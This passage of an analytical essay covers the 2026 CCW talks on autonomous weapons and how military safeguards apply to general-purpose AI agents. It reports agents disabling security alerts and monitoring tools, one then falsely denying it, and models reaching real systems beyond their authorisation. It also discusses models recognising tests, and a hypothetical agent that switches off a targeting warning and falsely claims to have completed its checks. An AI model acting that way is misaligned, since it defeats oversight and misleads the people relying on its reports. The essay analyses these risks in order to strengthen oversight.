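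Several of these changes removed ideas that Australian researchers had spent years on. Brazil regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability. Ireland regretted the loss of ethical perspectives and of legal reviews after a weapon is modified, an issue Copeland and Sanders had raised in 2020. The ICRC regretted the removal of a widely supported ban on unpredictable weapons. The United States said the group had needed more time to agree on when and how to review modified weapons.

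New Zealand asked for a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Australia did not speak in that discussion.

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had the support of a clear majority at the start of the week. A protocol is a treaty attached to the CCW, which already has five protocols. Supporters then gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States.

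| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
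| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions disappear |

States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist reported that the expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and that states will not decide whether it should be binding until it has been drafted. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 of the CCW's 128 members in favour of a binding instrument, though Jurist describes the 98 as either supporting one or being open to negotiating one.

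The change of verb probably matters less than the time spent on it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly asked a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. But that mandate named a convention, and states could vote when they disagreed. The CCW's new mandate names no convention and states cannot vote, so Russia or the United States can still veto a protocol in 2028. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that it was not a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. The ICRC's reading is more convincing, although two more years of drafting could produce useful text that states later adopt elsewhere.

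Neither Løvold nor Jurist describes what Australia said at the conference. Jurist names seven states that led the push for a binding protocol, including New Zealand but not Australia. However, the outcome meets both conditions that Australia and others had set a year earlier, because the work will stay in the CCW and nobody has prejudged the nature of the result.

Campaigners now have to choose between another two years in the CCW and a treaty without the states that blocked this one. Løvold thinks that states serious about protecting people will have to go elsewhere. On 3 December the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would be simpler to negotiate outside the CCW than a full set of rules, and it would show how committed Australia is to what Wong said. Australia could join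 without giving up the Ghost Bat, but Ghost Shark's loitering munitions might be harder to reconcile with the ban, depending on what they attack and who chooses the target.

### How much the letters mattered

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute counted 19 CCW members that had called for an outright ban. The 2026 figure of 98 measures support for a binding instrument, which could permit many autonomous weapons, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The years between them also included the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and long lobbying by the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots. States had begun to discuss the subject at the CCW in 2014, a year before the first letter.

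The letters probably had their greatest effect on who took part in the argument. Before 2015, a diplomat could dismiss killer robots as science fiction that worried activists and philosophers. That became much harder once thousands of AI researchers, and then the founders of DeepMind, said the technology was close. The autonomous drones used near Bakhmut showed that they were right.

Signing the letter did not bind the signatories' companies. Google, which owns DeepMind, promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and dropped the promise in February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. By then Google's competitors were working with armed forces. This was exactly the kind of race the letter had warned about, though Hassabis might say that circumstances had changed.

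There is also little sign that the letters changed Australian policy. The government still holds that existing law is enough, and since 2017 it has moved from funding research on autonomous systems to buying them in large numbers. KAIST gave way because the researchers could withhold their cooperation. Australian AI researchers could have put similar pressure on Defence by refusing its grants, but many of their universities had joined the TAS centre.

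## What carries over to more capable AI

Most of the Australian research concerns machines built for one military job. Armed forces have since begun to use general-purpose AI, especially language models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, and agents. Agents are language models that carry out long tasks by operating other software. The same model can help an accountant with a tax return and military staff with a target list. Some safeguards designed for weapons still work on such a system, but others depend on assumptions that no longer hold.

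### Four assumptions

| Assumption | The weapon in the valley | A general-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| The task is fixed | It attacks enemy infantry | It attempts whatever its users ask |
| Time and place have limits | One hour over one valley | It may run for days and use any system it can reach |
| Tests show how it will behave | Its classifier processes staged and real surrenders in the same way | It may recognise a test and behave differently |
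| It has no aims of its own | It has none | It pursues goals in ways its users may not want, and nobody can yet rule out hidden aims |

Rare faults are more likely to occur during longer tasks. If an agent does something unacceptable once in 10,000 steps, a 20-step task will almost always go well, but a 5,000-step task has a 39% chance of going wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks produced new kinds of failure that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring some access.

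Limits on where a system may operate can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were set up wrongly and the systems were real. The military case differs in that a commander who draws a boundary on a map knows where it is.

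The assumption about testing matters most for legal review. In the earlier example, 600 staged surrenders without an attack were good evidence that the valley weapon would attack fewer than one in 200 surrendering groups. Suppose an agent recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but weakens a safeguard in one in 20 real tasks. It would mistake only about six of 600 tests for real work, so the testers would have a 74% chance of seeing no failures (0.95^6 ≈ 0.74). They would then conclude that the failure rate in real tasks was below one in 200, when it was actually one in 20.

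It is much less clear whether agents have aims of their own. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October. One agent suppressed alerts to the company's security team, and another removed a monitoring tool and then falsely denied doing so. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents were too determined to finish the job, but it had no satisfying explanation.

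These incidents don't show that the agents wanted to escape supervision, but the result for someone relying on the alerts is the same whatever the cause.

They also make Sparrow's 2007 argument more relevant than when he wrote it. He imagined a machine that had reasons for what it did, and an agent that weighs whether to keep a safeguard is closer to that than a sea mine is. But his conclusion that nobody would be responsible still doesn't follow. Since October, anyone who gives an agent control over its own monitoring has had good reason to know the risk, and on Miller's account that is enough to blame them.

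### An agent that drafts a colonel's options

Suppose a brigade adds a language-model agent to its command system. The agent cannot fire weapons, but each morning it reads the night's reports and drafts three options for the colonel, each with a list of targets. She picks one, and her staff send its targets to armed drones.

One morning it makes four mistakes:

- It lists a farmhouse as an enemy command post because of a three-week-old report. The building is now a clinic with a red cross on the roof.
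- All three options are attacks, although it would be better to wait a day.
- A warning about protected sites keeps interrupting the draft, so the agent turns the warning off, treating "have this ready by six" as permission.
- Its covering note states that it has completed all the usual checks.

The Australian safeguards would catch some of these.

| Mistake | Checklist before use | Legal review | Veto in the weapon | Operator display |
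|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic on the target list | Unlikely | If it requires recent sources | If the camera recognises the cross | If it shows the report's date |
| No option to wait | Unlikely | Unlikely | No | No |
| Warning turned off | If it leads the team to restrict access | If it forbids such access | No | If separate software shows the warning's status |
| False statement about checks | No | No | No | If separate software records the checks |

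The checklist by Devitt and colleagues includes questions about how the AI works with its operators and what prevents misuse. To answer them properly, the team would have to list every setting the agent can change, and might well notice the warning. That would be worth an afternoon's work. The checklist also covers the types of decision the AI supports, which are much harder to specify for an agent. Staff who find the agent useful will soon ask it to draft orders and rank officers for promotion, and perhaps nobody will think to fill in the checklist again.

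Lawyers would first have to decide whether the agent needs a review. It should get one, because it proposes particular targets. The lawyers could set useful conditions, such as a maximum age for reports and no access to safety settings. But they couldn't simply repeat the surrender trials, because the agent produces a plan, and whether a plan is acceptable depends on the circumstances that day.

Updates would also be harder to handle. For the valley weapon, a sensible rule was to review any change that could affect a fact the approval depended on. For the agent, a new model, a new database or even a reworded instruction could affect such a fact, so the lawyers would have to review it constantly or approve it only for narrow tasks. I expect most would choose narrow tasks, which gives up some of the benefit of a general-purpose system.

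The veto on protected targets carries over best because it is built into the weapon, where the agent cannot change it. However, the drone does not react to emblems on its list of expected emblems. If the agent also fills in that list, it could enter the cross as a false emblem based on the same old report, and the drone would attack. An officer should therefore make that entry personally.

A display in the style of Hepworth and colleagues would state what the agent is doing, why, and what will happen next. For the stalled swarm, software could measure drone 14's distance from the centre and compare it with a known rule. But a language model's explanation of its own plan is output from the same model, and it may be fluent and wrong. OpenAI's second agent gave its user a false account of what it had done. The colonel's display should therefore take its facts from sources other than the model,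 such as the date on each report and an independent log of changed settings.

None of the four safeguards would reliably reveal the missing option. Sparrow and his fellow ethicist Adam Henschke anticipated something like this in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023). Military writers often compare a human-machine team to a centaur, with a human head directing a powerful body. Sparrow and Henschke expected many teams to be more like minotaurs, with a machine directing human bodies, because AI was improving at planning faster than robots were improving at physical work. The colonel still formally decides, but only among plans the agent wrote. A staff officer could draft one option before seeing the agent's, although this would take up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

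Investigators would also struggle to search the records. After its four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. Reviewing those at a minute each would take one person about 85 years of full-time work, so traceability at this scale requires using AI to check AI. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents.

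### Who checks the developer

A military lawyer can assess only what a supplier discloses, and outside reviewers of general-purpose AI have the same problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment (behaviour their developers did not intend). The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger.

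METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

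The reassurance that a system is too limited to do much damage gets weaker as models become more capable. It would be reasonable to approve the colonel's agent on that basis, but the approval should lapse when the supplier replaces the model.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. They made no redactions and changed none of their conclusions. This process was still more open than most Article 36 reviews.

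The lack of agreed tests is a deeper problem than access. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. DARPA's readiness levels for weapons could have the same problem, although a weapon's developers at least know what it is supposed to do.

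The AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in November 2025 as part of the industry department, is the obvious Australian body to run such tests. Its job is to test emerging AI systems and advise ministers and regulators about their risks, but the announcement gave it no specific role in military AI. A formal arrangement to share its test results with Defence would make sense, because they would help Defence's Accountable Officers decide whether to accept a language model's risks.

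### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's demands

In the United States, Anthropic and the Pentagon have already clashed over who sets the limits on Claude's use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The March court order reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* records Anthropic's position that Claude was not ready for safe use in either. Unlike Sparrow's argument about respect, this objection would no longer apply if Claude became reliable enough.

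The government responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It also ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on non-military work, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In August the court called the evidence behind these actions "slim" and found that they were unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

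A separate designation, under a 2018 procurement law, went to a federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September the court upheld it by two judges to one in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). (The Department of War is the Department of Defense under its new name.) The majority relied on three main facts:

- Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself.
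- These had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once.
- A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation overseas had left the department unsure that it would work as needed.

The majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

The department's worry is reasonable. An officer who discovers during an operation that the software will not perform a lawful task has a serious problem, and the enemy may have software without such limits. Thayer (2026) argues on these grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of essential AI should not keep control over lawful military uses.

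But this is a better reason to choose another supplier than to treat Anthropic as a security threat. The 2018 law defines the risk in terms of sabotage, malicious functions and other manipulation of a product, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly and put them in a contract. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The department had also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). That seems odd if Claude was dangerous, though the department may have needed time to replace it.

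On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute tests several of the Australian arguments. Galliott wanted designers to take responsibility in advance for preventing harm, as Anthropic does with its limits. Baker regards a weapon as a tool for carrying out its commander's decisions, which is closer to the Pentagon's view. MinAI avoids the conflict because the armed forces choose to install the veto and can override it before launch. With Claude, the supplier sets the restrictions. A military will probably accept a safeguard much more readily if it controls the exceptions, but then the safeguard gives little protection against the military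 itself.

Australia relies on existing law, so its position is close to "all lawful purposes". If Defence licenses an American model, the developer's limits may be stricter than Australia's.

### Walsh and Sparrow on superintelligence

Toby Walsh has worried more about what people will do with limited AI than about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), he gave several reasons to doubt that machines would rapidly improve themselves to that point. Thinking faster is not the same as being smarter, since a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. Each improvement might also be harder than the last, and a machine that is good at a task may not be good at building better machines.

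Some of these arguments have held up better than others. Improvements may get harder to find, but the systems searching for them have become far more capable, and Anthropic now has a formal threshold for the automation of AI research. Cotra reports that some researchers and industry leaders consider the risk of losing control of AI urgent enough to justify slowing its development. Even if Walsh is right about superintelligence, today's agents are not necessarily safe, because an agent doesn't need to be superintelligent to turn off an alert.

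Sparrow engages more directly with research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master* (2023), he argues that a superintelligent AI would be a disaster even if alignment succeeded and the AI cared about human interests. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, under which people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that power is never used. Humans would be unfree in this sense under a superintelligent AI, like pets with a kind owner. Sparrow concludes that if AI research really might lead to superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do it at all.

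As in his argument about respect, Sparrow cares about the relationship between people and machines as well as the outcome. The obvious objection is that many people would accept some loss of freedom in return for a benevolent AI that might cure diseases and prevent wars. His argument is also much weaker against an AI that people can reliably correct or switch off, since it would not have unchecked power over them. It is therefore a good argument for keeping control of AI even if its values seem good. Miller also wants people to keep control when he insists on an override for weapons.

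### A first test or a different problem

Weapons are arguably the first serious test of human control over AI. Armed forces have long experience of delegating lethal decisions and holding someone to account afterwards. Limits on autonomous weapons also face much the same political obstacle as limits on more capable AI, because each side fears that restraint will help its rivals. If governments cannot agree that a person should decide whom to kill, they will probably find it even harder to agree on limits to AI that promises wealth as well as military power.

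The two problems also overlap in practice. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude could be deployed to identify a target, determine that the conditions for attack were met and launch a strike. A rule for autonomous weapons would then also cover one use of general-purpose AI.

The opposing view is that the problems differ in kind. People choose whether to hand a decision to a weapon, but they may lose control of advanced agents without ever meaning to give it up. Military testers expect the enemy to deceive the machine, but testers of advanced AI also have to consider whether the machine is deceiving them. A loitering weapon eventually runs out of fuel, whereas software can keep running wherever it has access to a computer.

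A treaty on weapons would also miss many of the places where this could happen. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Those agents are not weapons, so the treaty would not cover them.

The second view is more convincing about testing, and the first about institutions. Clean trials are much weaker evidence when an agent may recognise that it is being tested, but requiring a named officer to approve each update is useful for either kind of system. Governments also cannot deal with weapons first and leave the rest for later, because the CCW's experts have until 2028 to draft their instrument, while OpenAI's two monitoring incidents came to light within days of each other.
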